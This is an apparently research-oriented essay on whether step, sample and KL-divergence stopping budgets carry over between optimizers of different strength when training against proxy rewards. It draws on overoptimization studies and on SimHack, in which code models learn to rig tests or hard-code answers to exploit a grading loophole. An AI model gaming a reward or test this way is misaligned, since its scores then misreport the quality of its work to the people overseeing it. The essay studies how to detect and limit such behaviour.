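# Whether Step and Divergence Budgets Transfer Between Optimizers of Different Strength

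## What is a stopping budget, and what would it mean for one to transfer?

Developers train many AI systems against a proxy, an imperfect objective that stands in for the real one because nobody can write the real one down or afford to measure it all the time. The proxy may be a reward model (a neural network that predicts which of two outputs a person would prefer), an automated judge, or a learned simulator of some environment. Optimizing it usually helps for a while. Then the system starts to find exploits, behaviours that score well on the proxy and badly on the true objective, and from there on more optimization makes things worse. A stopping budget is a limit on how far the optimization may go: so many training steps, so many samples, or so much distance between the new policy and the one it started from. ("Policy" is the field's word for the model seen as a way of choosing outputs.)

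A stopping budget usually comes from one or a few runs of one optimizer, where "optimizer" means the algorithm, its hyperparameters and the model being trained, taken together. Whether the same budget still works for a faster or more capable optimizer depends on what the budget counts and on what "works" means.

### The curve

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to summarize Reddit posts. Human labelers compared pairs of summaries, and the team trained a reward model to predict their choices. They then used PPO (proximal policy optimization), a reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the policy in many small updates, to raise the policy's score on the reward model. To test how far they could optimize against the reward model, they trained policies against an early version of it to varying degrees and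 asked labelers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, the labelers' approval fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model was anti-correlated with human preference.

Human judgments are too expensive to collect at every point of such a curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) therefore uses a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and calls its score the gold reward. This model also labelled the training data for smaller proxy reward models (3 million to 3 billion parameters), and the experimenters could measure both scores at as many points as they liked. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold reward rose to a peak and then fell, a decline known as overoptimization.

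One of their examples shows an exploit on a very small scale. The optimizer here is best-of-n: draw n answers from the starting policy and keep the one with the highest proxy score. The question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10 the winner was "A sponge", at 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. With n = 100 the winner was some nonsense about a tornado, at 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. (Single questions are noisy, and at n = 30,000 the gold score for this one was back up to 0.55. The smooth hump only appears in averages over many questions.)

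*Over Optimization*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback, distinguishes this from overfitting, which it resembles. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy does better on the proxy even with new prompts, but the proxy doesn't quite match the true objective. Checking the proxy score on held-out prompts therefore won't reveal the peak. Finding it requires measuring something closer to the true objective.

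Other studies have also found the hump. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reproduced it with open models. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows that best-of-n accuracy on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, rises and then falls as n grows. In robotics, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that as n grows, the method increasingly selects actions whose predicted scores are too high.

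True reward does not always rise and then fall, though. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, proved that for best-of-n and some related samplers, expected true reward is either monotone in the amount of optimization or has exactly one turning point. It can therefore follow four shapes: steady improvement, rise then fall, fall then rise, and steady decline. Only rise then fall has a peak partway through, and under steady decline the right budget is zero. The proof covers families of samplers controlled by a single parameter, not a policy that changes by gradient steps.

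### What a budget can count

The simplest budget counts training steps. Coste and colleagues, for example, ran PPO for 3,000 steps. Each step is one update of the policy, so its size depends on the learning rate, the batch and the rest of the training setup. A similar budget counts samples or proxy queries, which are the outputs that the optimizer generates and the proxy scores. For best-of-n, the natural unit is n, the number of draws per prompt.

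Divergence budgets count something else, namely how far the policy has moved, however it got there. The usual measure is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence from the reference policy, which is the starting policy:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

The KL divergence of the new policy from the reference policy is the average logarithm of the density ratio over outputs y sampled from the new policy. The density ratio is how many times more likely y is under the new policy than under the reference policy. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. In practice, the average is also taken over prompts.

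For a trained language model, one has to estimate the KL divergence from samples. Coste and colleagues note that the plain average of log ratios is noisy and can be negative, which a true KL never is, so they averaged half the squared log ratio instead. The two estimates agree well only when the policies are close. A log ratio of 10 counts as 10 in the plain average and 50 in theirs. Anyone who copies a KL budget from one paper into another codebase should first check that both use the same estimator.

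KL also appears as a penalty. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard form, in which the optimizer maximizes the proxy reward minus β times the KL. β sets the strength of the penalty but doesn't cap the KL, so the policy's final divergence also depends on the proxy and on how close the optimizer gets to the optimum. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty acted much like early stopping (the gold reward depended on the KL reached and not on β), though they warn that this result may be sensitive to hyperparameters. *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead limits how fast KL can grow, ending a trial when the growth is too fast for several consecutive steps. This limit is meant to discard unpromising configurations, not to protect the true objective.

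For best-of-n nobody needs to estimate anything, or so the literature long assumed. Rank all the reference policy's outputs by proxy score and let u, between 0 and 1, be an output's percentile. The best of n draws has density $n u^{n-1}$ over percentiles, and because the reference policy's density is 1 everywhere, this is also the density ratio. The average of log u under the new density is −1/n, so

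$$\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{bon}} = \log n + (n-1)\left(-\tfrac{1}{n}\right) = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

At n = 1,000 this gives about 5.9 nats, so selected outputs are, in the geometric mean, about 370 times more likely than they were before selection. At n = 60,000, the largest value Gao and colleagues tried, it gives about 10 nats. Each doubling of n adds roughly 0.7 nats and requires as many new draws as have already been made.

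The formula appears in a footnote of the paper by Stiennon and colleagues, and later work used it as an equality. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is in general only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n can at most always pick the better one, which is log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats from the reference policy, but the formula grows without limit as n increases. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, gives conditions for equality: every output has its own score, there are infinitely many outputs, and the distribution of scores is continuous and strictly increasing. A language model with a length limit has finitely many outputs, so it doesn't strictly meet these conditions.

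If no single output has probability above δ, Beirami and colleagues bound the error in the best-of-n divergence formula by 2n(n−1)δ, so the formula is accurate when n²δ is far below 1. At n = 1,000, that requires δ well under one in a million. Long free-form answers will often meet this condition, but one-word answers won't. When the formula is inaccurate, it overstates the divergence, so a best-of-n run labelled "5.9 nats" may have moved less than that. Reusing 5.9 nats as the budget for another optimizer would then let it diverge further than the calibration tested.

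### Reading a budget off a run

Developers calibrate a stopping budget by running one optimizer against the proxy and measuring the true objective, or the best available stand-in, at a series of checkpoints. They note the step count, n or KL at which that measurement peaks, and stop later runs there.

Khalaf and colleagues turn this into an algorithm, HedgeTune, which takes a set of outputs with both proxy and true scores and solves for the peak, which they call the "hacking threshold". In soft best-of-n, for example, the sampler draws n outputs and picks one at random with a bias towards high proxy scores. As the bias increases, true reward peaks where it has zero covariance with proxy percentile among the outputs the sampler selects at that bias. The peak therefore depends on which outputs the optimizer produces at that setting, as well as on how good the proxy is. HedgeTune has a separate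 condition for each of the three samplers they study.

The peak also depends on the metric. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* reports that in the robot experiments, with 75 candidates to choose from, no single degree of softness was best both for completing tasks safely and for avoiding constraint violations across the kinds of scoring error tested.

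Within one method a calibrated budget can be quite solid. Gao and colleagues write d for the square root of the KL and fit best-of-n gold reward with

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where this β is a fitted constant and has nothing to do with the penalty. The peak sits at d = α/2β. They chose the formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000 and it then predicted the curve out to n = 60,000, which is a real advance prediction. But α and β are fitted to best-of-n against a particular proxy, and reinforcement learning needed a different formula.

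The reason to reuse a budget is to avoid calibration, which takes a lot of resources. One best-of-n sweep to n = 12,500 (about 8.4 nats) over 1,000 prompts took Coste and colleagues around 700 GPU-hours, even with a model rather than a person as the gold standard. Some checks take fewer resources. Lambert describes a run by Bai and colleagues (2022), who split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimized against only one of them. Gains on that model stopped carrying over to the other at about 150,000 training samples. But two reward models built from the same kind of data probably share errors, so a check like this can miss the point where true quality peaks.

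### Three ways to be a stronger optimizer

"Stronger" could mean any of the following, and an optimizer can have one without the others.

- Faster per step: each update raises the proxy score more. A higher learning rate is enough.
- More sample-efficient: the optimizer needs fewer scored outputs for the same proxy gain.
- More proxy gain per nat: the optimizer gets the same proxy score while staying closer to the reference policy.

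Best-of-n shows how much an optimizer's use of steps, samples and divergence can differ. It takes no training steps and needs many samples, but it gains a lot of reward per nat of divergence from the starting model. Stiennon and colleagues found that, at equal average reward, their PPO policy was farther from the starting model than best-of-n was.

A KL limit caps the expected proxy reward that any optimizer can reach, however capable it is. Mroueh sets out the optimal policy, which multiplies each output's reference probability by exp(r/λ), where r is the output's proxy reward, and rescales, with λ chosen to use up the limit. Simple sampling already comes close to this optimum. According to Khalaf and colleagues, if proxy scores are uniformly distributed, a variant of best-of-n with a random number of draws lands within 0.007 nats of it at equal proxy score. PPO uses more KL than sampling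 does, which suggests that reinforcement learning could still gain more proxy reward per nat. A successor that did so would reach a higher proxy score within a KL budget calibrated on PPO.

A more capable policy could plausibly be stronger in any of the three senses. It may turn the same feedback into a larger useful change per update. It may already produce a given exploit occasionally, so that fewer samples are needed to find and reinforce it. Or it may represent the relevant behaviour precisely enough to change it and little else, which uses few nats of KL. Lambert lists bigger policies among the remedies for overoptimization because they can raise reward at a smaller KL. But under a fixed KL budget, the same property can worsen overoptimization, because the policy can optimize further before reaching the limit. Whether real policies behave this way is an empirical question. Gao and colleagues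 expected something similar but did not see it in the two policy sizes they compared.

### Two meanings of transfer

Suppose a team calibrates on optimizer A, finds the peak at 6 nats, and wants to use 6 nats for optimizer B. The team might be hoping for either of two different things.

One possible meaning is same-peak transfer, where B's gold reward also peaks at about 6 nats. If this holds, stopping there gives the team B's highest gold reward. B is then on average no worse than the reference policy, because its path starts at that policy and a peak can't be lower than the start. If B instead peaks at 20 nats, stopping at 6 misses some of the benefit but probably harms nobody. If B peaks at 2, the team ships an overoptimized policy and can't tell from the KL measurement that anything is wrong.

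The other sense in which a 6-nat budget could transfer is that no policy within 6 nats of the reference policy, whichever optimizer found it, loses more than a stated amount of true reward. This is bounded-harm transfer. It requires a worst-case bound, which may hold for both A and B even if their true reward peaks at very different divergences. Matching peaks don't establish such a bound, because ten optimizers could all peak at 6 nats while a policy that none of them reached, at only 3 nats, loses far more true reward than the bound allows.

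Experiments can test same-peak transfer directly, one pair of optimizers at a time, and a single clear mismatch refutes it as a general rule. Agreement among the optimizers tried so far supports it only for similar optimizers. Experiments can also refute a claim of bounded harm by finding one bad policy within the budget, but they cannot establish the claim, because it covers policies that nobody has trained yet. Establishing it requires a proof, and someone must then check the proof's assumptions about the reference policy and the true reward.

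## Why does the safe number of training steps depend on the optimizer?

Using a step budget means assuming that exploits will take about as long to spread in the next run as they did in the measured run. Even a very simple model of that spread shows how easily this assumption can fail.

### How long an exploit takes to spread

Suppose a policy can respond in only two ways, honestly or with an exploit, and the exploit scores Δ higher on the proxy. Let p be the probability of the exploit. The policy has one trainable parameter, the log-odds of the exploit, logit p = log(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 when p is 50% and very negative when the exploit is rare.

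The expected proxy score is the honest score plus pΔ, and its slope with respect to the log-odds is p(1 − p)Δ. Ordinary policy gradient moves the parameter by the learning rate η times this slope. Natural policy gradient first divides the slope by the Fisher information, which measures how much the policy's behaviour changes when the parameter moves a little. Here the Fisher information is p(1 − p), so that factor cancels and every step adds the same amount:

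$$\operatorname{logit} p(t) = \operatorname{logit} p(0) + \eta \Delta t$$

If p(0) = 0.0001 and ηΔ = 0.01, the exploit reaches 50% after 9.21/0.01, or about 921 steps. Doubling the learning rate η halves that to about 460 steps. At the original η, making the exploit 100 times more common at the start, with p(0) = 0.01, has about the same effect.

When log-odds grow steadily, p can appear to jump suddenly. The exploit makes up 1% of outputs at step 461, 10% at step 701, and 90% by step 1,141. A team that tolerates 1% would set its budget at 461 steps. But if the next run uses twice the learning rate, the exploit will make up half of all outputs by step 461, and at three times the learning rate it will make up 99%.

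An optimizer that learns only from sampled outputs also can't reinforce an exploit before it samples one. If each step uses B rollouts (sampled attempts at a task), the first exploit appears after about 1/(Bp(0)) steps on average. For p(0) = 0.0001 and B = 256, that is 39 steps, which adds little to the 921 steps that the growth then takes. For p(0) = 0.000001, it is about 3,900 steps, nearly three times the 1,382 that the growth then takes. The wait varies by chance, and in about one run in twenty it is more than three times the average.

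The model omits the fact that real policies have many behaviours and that what they learn on one prompt changes their behaviour on others. It also omits improvement in the honest behaviour during training, which shrinks Δ, and the effects of sampling noise, momentum, clipping and learning-rate schedules on step size. Nor does it include a KL penalty, which can stop the exploit's growth altogether. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for training image generators, gives a formula for the policy that maximizes proxy reward minus β times the KL. With two behaviours, the formula gives final log-odds of logit p(0) + Δ/β, so with Δ = 1 and p(0) = 0.0001 the exploit reaches 50% only if β is below about 0.11.

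### Predicting the onset of hacking before a run

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, tested how much timing varies in real training and whether it can be predicted. They trained two open language models, Qwen3 with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, to solve LeetCode programming problems, and deliberately left a loophole in the grading. In the main environment, the prompt mentions a test function called run_tests() without showing it, so a policy can write its own version that passes anything and collect full reward. In the second environment, the policy can hard-code the answers to the example tests in the prompt. The dataset covers 325 runs under 33 training recipes and took about 9,000 GPU-hours.

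They define a recipe as the initial policy, the curriculum (which prompts come up, and in what order) and the hyperparameters, such as the learning rate and the number of rollouts per prompt. Onset is the first training step at which at least half of the rollouts hack. If a run never reaches that point, they use the last step of the training horizon as its onset. Onset is a late marker for setting a stopping budget, because in the log-odds model above, the exploit passes 1% in half the time it takes to reach 50%. Onset also differs from the peak in true reward, because the detector counts some rollouts as hacks even though they contain a correct solution next to a rigged test.

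Deng and colleagues found that a policy with a higher initial hacking rate sometimes took much longer to reach onset than one with a lower rate. Onset also shifted a good deal when they kept the initial policy fixed and changed the curriculum, the rollout count or the learning rate, or reran the same recipe with a new random seed.

One possible reason is that the reward they used is the same for a correct solution as for a successful hack, so hacking has an advantage only over failed attempts. In the log-odds model, a policy that initially hacks 0.01% of the time and otherwise always fails reaches 50% hacking at step 921, as before. A policy that initially hacks 1% of the time but solves 80% of the problems when it doesn't hack needs about 2,300 steps, because its correct solutions cut Δ to a fifth. This reasoning is also consistent with their result that hacking began earlier under an easy-first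 curriculum than under many other orderings. They suggest that this curriculum leaves the hard problems for late in training, when correct solutions are rare and compete less with the hacks.

SimHack, the simulator, tries to predict onset without running the target recipe. For each prompt it keeps three probabilities: correct, hacking and other. At every simulated step it draws rollouts for the prompts that the recipe schedules, then shifts the log-odds on all prompts according to what it drew. Momentum aside, the shift x away from the initial log-odds follows

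$$x_{t+1} = (1 + \eta_t A_t)\,x_t + \eta_t b_t$$

where A and b depend on the sampled rollouts through parameters that the experimenters fit to real runs. With A = 0 and a constant b and η, this is the straight line of the two-behaviour model. A nonzero A lets existing tendencies compound or fade, and b includes the influence of one prompt on another.

For the main test, they fitted the simulator to ten runs of the small model under a single recipe. They then used it to predict how training the large model would go under eight recipes. The only data they used from the large model were rollouts taken before training. Each prediction came from 100 simulated runs. As a baseline, they used five real runs of the target recipe to predict five others.

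| Measure, averaged over eight recipes | SimHack | Five real runs of the same recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Relative error in median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Loss on the early tail (20th percentile of onset) | 7.9% | 8.3% |
| Rank correlation across recipes | 0.85 | 0.67 |

The right-hand column matters most for step budgets. An estimate from five full runs was off by nearly a quarter from the median onset of five more runs with the same recipe and optimizer. A team that calibrates on one run and reuses the number must allow for at least that much scatter.

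The simulator's result is good but narrower than the averages suggest. For the one recipe with a lower learning rate, both methods have zero error, probably because most of its runs never reached onset and all received the same final step. Without that recipe, the average errors are about 13% and 27%. The recipe is therefore weak evidence on whether the simulator handles learning rates well, although separate comparisons in the paper show it following the shift. On the early tail, which a cautious stopping rule would use, SimHack barely beats the five real runs on average and does clearly worse for the recipe with 32 rollouts per prompt. All eight recipes also use the same loophole and the same algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization, which compares each rollout with others for the same prompt). Deng and colleagues say one could adapt the update rule to other algorithms, but they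 don't test this.

The tool looks useful for choosing among recipes. In real training runs, four curricula selected by simulation reached onset 96.6% later, on average, than four baseline orderings. Fitting took about 133 GPU-hours, less compute than three real runs of the large model.

### A faster optimizer on the same proxy

Image generation offers a much larger jump in optimizer strength than any of these recipes. A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise over many steps (50 in the experiments below). The usual proxies are neural networks that score images for beauty or likely human preference. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) introduced DDPO, a policy-gradient method that treats each denoising step as an action. DDPO uses the proxy only to give each finished image a single score.

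The scorer is a neural network, so it can also be differentiated. In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) used a method called DRaFT, which backpropagates the score through the scorer and the denoising steps into the model's weights, so every image shows which changes would raise its score. Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023) developed a similar method, AlignProp, in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*.

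Clark and colleagues report that DRaFT maximized the score from a predictor of aesthetic ratings more than 200 times faster than DDPO, with 45 animal names as prompts. DDPO needed 50,000 scored images to reach 7.4 on the ten-point scale. Prabhudesai and colleagues report a 25-fold advantage in data efficiency for AlignProp. It reached a score of 2.8 on a human-preference proxy in 48 minutes, while DDPO took about 23 hours on the same hardware.

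The backpropagation methods also overoptimized sooner than DDPO, so a step budget calibrated on DDPO would have been useless for them. The most direct evidence comes from images that Prabhudesai and colleagues saved at equal numbers of gradient steps. By step 14, ReFL, an older backpropagation method, had overoptimized, while DDPO showed little change from the original model early in training. The first version of Prabhudesai and colleagues' own method, which backpropagated through all 50 denoising steps, collapsed within two training epochs and produced the same image whatever the prompt. They fixed this by backpropagating through a random number of denoising steps. For the aesthetic proxy, which ignores the prompt, they also stopped training at the seventh epoch, because pushing the score too high can break the match between image and text.

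For proxy queries, the case is good but indirect. Clark and colleagues saw images improve at first and then collapse into near-copies of one high-scoring picture. They don't give the query count at which this began, but their small runs used 2,000 steps of 4 images, or about 8,000 images. If the collapse happened within a run of that length, it came before DRaFT had generated a sixth of the images that DDPO needed just to reach 7.4. The evidence lacks a plot of an independent measure of quality against the number of queries for both kinds of optimizer. Black and colleagues chose not to study overoptimization. The survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) credits the differentiable methods with greater speed and often better final performance, but that doesn't show when quality began to decline.

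AlignProp, the faster optimizer, needed its own stopping point. When stopped there, it produced a better model than DDPO. In paired comparisons on the human-preference proxy, raters preferred AlignProp's image quality 82% of the time.

*Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the difference as a trade-off in which reinforcement learning is less prone to overoptimization but less sample-efficient. But a slower optimizer will always look less prone at an equal number of steps, because it hasn't raised the proxy score as much. Comparing quality at equal proxy score would separate robustness from slowness. Policy gradient also overoptimizes eventually. *iADD* (Neupane, Adhikari and colleagues, 2026) shows DDPO's images turning cartoonish and over-saturated as its reward rises.

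More recent methods try to get speed without the damage. He and colleagues argue that a KL penalty on every sample slows learning, because the starting model is usually poor and the penalty grows as the policy moves away from it. GARDO applies the penalty only to the samples whose proxy score looks least trustworthy, roughly 10% of a batch. It finds them by checking whether an image ranks much higher on the proxy than on two other reward models. It also replaces the reference policy with a recent copy of the trained one from time to time. They report less reward hacking with no loss of sample efficiency. If that holds up, speed alone doesn't fix the amount of exploitation, and two optimizers with similar learning curves could need different budgets. (The moving reference also means that a KL measured against it no longer gives the distance from the original model.)

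### What rescaling can and can't repair

A team can convert the step budget when optimizers differ in scale, and the learning rate is the easiest such difference to handle. In the log-odds model, only the product ηt of learning rate and step count matters, so a team can measure the budget as the sum of the learning rates over all steps. Doubling the learning rate therefore halves the number of steps allowed. A cosine schedule that decays from its maximum to zero has about half the sum of a constant schedule at that maximum over the same number of steps, so it allows about twice as many steps.

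Raising the learning rate η doesn't shorten the wait for the first exploit, so the conversion is safer in one direction than in the other. With p(0) = 0.000001, 256 rollouts per step and ηΔ = 0.01, the wait and the growth together take about 5,290 steps, or about 4,600 at double the learning rate. If a team halves the slow run's budget for the fast run, it stops early and loses some benefit. Doubling the fast run's budget for the slow run allows 9,200 steps, which is far past the point where the exploit takes over.

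The effect of batch size is less simple, because the exploit's growth depends on the number of steps, while the wait for it to first appear depends on the number of samples. From p(0) = 0.0001, the exploit reaches 50% after about 960 steps at 256 rollouts per step, or 246,000 samples. At 1,024 rollouts per step, it takes about 931 steps, but 953,000 samples. A budget of 953,000 samples, calibrated on the large batch, would therefore allow the small-batch run about 3,700 steps. If the team raises the learning rate in proportion to the batch size, growth and the wait both depend on the number of samples, so a sample budget carries over. The large-batch run then reaches 50% after about 240 steps, which is again 246,000 samples.

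Even this fails with GRPO, because extra rollouts per prompt also change the size of the update. GRPO computes each rollout's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If only one rollout in a group of 16 succeeds, and it does so by hacking, its advantage is about 3.9. In a group of 64, it is about 7.9. GRPO then averages over the group, so this one hack moves the policy only about half as much in the larger group (7.9/64 against 3.9/16). But a group of 64 is about four times as likely to contain a rare hack, so over many steps the larger group reinforces the hack about twice as much on average. This fits the earlier onset of hacking that Deng and colleagues saw with more rollouts per prompt.

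No single factor converts step counts between ordinary policy gradient and natural policy gradient, even in a world with only two behaviours. Ordinary policy gradient keeps the factor p(1 − p) that natural policy gradient cancels, so each step barely changes the probability of a rare exploit. With ηΔ = 0.01 and p(0) = 0.0001, it needs about a million steps to reach 50%, nearly 1,100 times as many as natural policy gradient. From p(0) = 0.01, it needs about 10,800, or 24 times as many. The right conversion factor depends on how common the exploit was at the start, which a team usually doesn't know for an exploit it hasn't found.

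The image results are consistent with this. Two groups measured how much faster reward backpropagation raises the proxy score than DDPO does, and got 25 times and more than 200 times. Their proxies, settings and DDPO runs differed, so neither figure is wrong, but neither can be used to convert budgets between the two optimizers. The time at which quality falls also may not scale by the same factor as the proxy score's rate of increase.

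Rescaling also doesn't help when the new run differs in p(0) or Δ, as it may with another curriculum, another loophole or a more capable initial policy. Stopping at a fixed proxy score instead of a fixed step would remove differences due only to speed, and it would have stopped the fast image methods much sooner than a step count borrowed from DDPO. But the damage at a given score also varies. Neupane and colleagues report that their method keeps more diversity than DDPO at the same prompt-matching score. Clark and colleagues found a similar difference within a single training run, using one preference model for training and another for evaluation. Training to the end and then scaling down the learned weight change carried over to the second model better than stopping early did.

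## Does a KL budget mean the same for different optimization methods?

A KL budget avoids the trouble with learning rates and batch sizes, but different methods may still peak at different KL divergences. When Gao and colleagues ran best-of-n and PPO against the same proxy reward models, the gold reward peaked at a different KL divergence for each method.

### Two methods, two curves

Their starting policy was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on human-written demonstrations. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team trained the proxies on 90,000 of them. They then optimized the policy against each proxy by best-of-n and by PPO without a KL penalty. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy's average score was zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1.

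For best-of-n they fitted R = d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL and the peak lies at d = α/2β. The formula for reinforcement learning has a logarithm in it:

$$R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Each method has its own α and β. Larger proxies have a smaller β, which means less overoptimization. The formulas use d because KL behaves like a squared distance for small changes.

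The reinforcement learning curve peaks where its slope, α − β log d − β, is zero:

$$d^*_{\mathrm{RL}} = \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{\beta} - 1\right)$$

The two peaks can be far apart. In an invented example where α = 1 for both methods, best-of-n with β = 0.25 peaks at d = 2, or 4 nats, while reinforcement learning with β = 0.4 peaks at d = 4.48, or about 20 nats.

Only the ratio of α to β sets the position of the peak, so α = 0.6 and β = 0.24 also put it at 20 nats. Those values look more like the real curves, in which PPO gains less than best-of-n over the first few nats but reaches a higher peak. A team that stops this PPO run at the best-of-n budget of 4 nats gets a gold reward of 0.87, instead of the 1.08 it would reach at 20 nats. Running best-of-n to 20 nats is a worse mistake, because the gold reward falls to about −0.53, which is lower than with no optimization.

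Nobody will make that mistake with best-of-n in practice, because reaching 20 nats takes more than a billion draws per prompt. But a trained policy that used KL as efficiently as best-of-n wouldn't need all those draws, and a 20-nat budget calibrated on PPO would let it go far past its peak.

The formulas also imply different margins for error. Whatever the coefficients, the gold reward returns to zero at four times the peak's KL with best-of-n and at e² ≈ 7.4 times the peak's KL with reinforcement learning. Going to twice the peak's KL loses about 17% of the peak gain with best-of-n and about 8% with reinforcement learning. So a rule such as "never exceed twice the measured peak" permits a larger loss with best-of-n than with reinforcement learning.

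I wouldn't rely heavily on the reinforcement learning formula. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it can't be right near that point, and Gao and colleagues kept it because the alternatives fitted or extrapolated worse. It was also never tested by advance prediction, as the best-of-n formula was.

Retraining the proxy during a run also moves the peak. Suppose a team splits a run into k stages of equal distance and trains a fresh proxy before each one. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, the gold reward gains an extra βd log k, and the peak lies k times as far out in d, at k² times the KL. With four stages, the KL budget would be 16 times as large. This is a simplified calculation by Gao and colleagues, not an experiment, and they expect it to fail once the stages get too short.

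### Where the extra KL goes

In PPO runs without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. One would expect this if the policy keeps moving in about the same direction, because its distance from the start then grows in proportion to the step count, and KL grows with the square of the distance. Steps in random directions would partly cancel, and KL would grow only in proportion to the step count. In best-of-n, KL grows with log n. Going from 5 to 10 nats therefore takes PPO about 1.4 times as many steps and best-of-n about 150 times as many draws.

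This explains how PPO gets to high KL so easily, but not why it has less to show for each nat. For that it helps to compare any policy π with the most efficient one. That is Mroueh's optimal policy, which weights each output by exp(r/λ), with r the proxy reward. Call it π_λ, and let Z be its rescaling constant. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) uses the following identity to compare best-of-n with π_λ, and the algebra works for any other policy too:

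$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\lambda) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \tfrac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] + \log Z$$

Now choose λ so that π_λ has the same expected proxy reward as π. The last two terms then add up to minus the KL of π_λ from the reference policy, and so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\lambda\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\lambda)$$

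A method's KL is the least KL needed to reach its proxy score, plus its policy's distance from the policy that reaches that score with the least KL. PPO's extra nats are all in the second term. They come from changes that don't raise the average proxy score. These changes may be harmless, such as different phrasing, or they may help or damage the true objective. A KL measurement gives only the sum of the two terms, and the split can be very different for two optimizers with the same KL.

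The inefficiency seems to come from how reinforcement learning runs in practice, not from its objective. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which best-of-n often had a better win rate than KL-regularized reinforcement learning at a given KL. It also cites theoretical work showing that, given an optimal reward, best-of-n and the ideal solution of the KL-constrained problem become equivalent in the limit. A better reinforcement learning algorithm could therefore close the gap.

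### Samplers that share a ranking

A KL budget nearly carries over within one family of methods. One member is best-of-n with a random number of draws. Khalaf and colleagues found that, when proxy scores are uniformly distributed, this method needs at most 0.007 nats more KL than the most efficient policy with the same proxy score. By the identity above, that difference is also the KL between the two policies, so by Pinsker's inequality, no set of outputs can be more than about 6 percentage points more likely under one than under the other. Their gold rewards at a given KL must also be close, unless a few outputs have extreme gold scores.

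This works because such samplers only reweight the reference policy's outputs. They rank the outputs by proxy score and put more weight on the top of the ranking, all in nearly the same way.

Reading a budget off such a sampler still requires that its gold reward have only one peak. Khalaf and colleagues state their theorem, that there is at most one turning point, for any bounded true reward. That is too broad. Suppose that the true reward is 1 for outputs between the 90th and 99th proxy percentiles and for the top 0.01%, and 0 for everything else. The expected true reward of best-of-n is then

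$$0.99^n - 0.9^n + 1 - 0.9999^n$$

This rises to 0.71 at n = 25, falls to about 0.05 at n = 460, and rises again to 0.63 at n = 10,000. A team that measured only at n = 1 and n = 10,000 would see a large improvement and miss the drop in between.

For best-of-n, the conclusion holds under the extra condition that the true reward rises and then falls as the proxy percentile increases. The average true reward then has at most one peak as n grows, because the best-of-n weights have a property called total positivity, which is also among the theorem's conditions. The extra condition is plausible for a proxy that is roughly right until its very highest scores. The same paper's synthetic experiment uses such a proxy, which equals the true reward except among the top-scoring outputs, where the relation reverses. But the condition is an assumption about the proxy's errors, and a team should check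 it by measuring at several values of n.

### The proxy score as a budget

Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare the amount of optimization between algorithms. They found it reliable within one method, where even policies of two different sizes reached their peak gold reward at almost the same KL. It is unreliable across methods because some changes to a policy raise KL without affecting the proxy or gold reward, while small, well-aimed changes can alter behaviour a lot and add little KL.

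They suggest the proxy score as another measure, since best-of-n and PPO both optimize it directly. When they plotted gold reward against proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike than they had against KL. But PPO at first needed a higher proxy score than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, and it later peaked at a higher gold reward.

The match is imperfect because best-of-n only chooses among outputs that the reference policy already produces, while training changes what the policy produces. Under best-of-n, the average gold reward of answers that score, say, 1.2 on the proxy stays the same however large n gets. Training can change that average, because the policy can learn to reach 1.2 with answers that are better or worse than the reference policy's answers at the same score.

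If the proxy were simply the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, selection could never make the gold reward fall. Each unit of proxy score would be worth a fixed fraction of a unit of gold reward,

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

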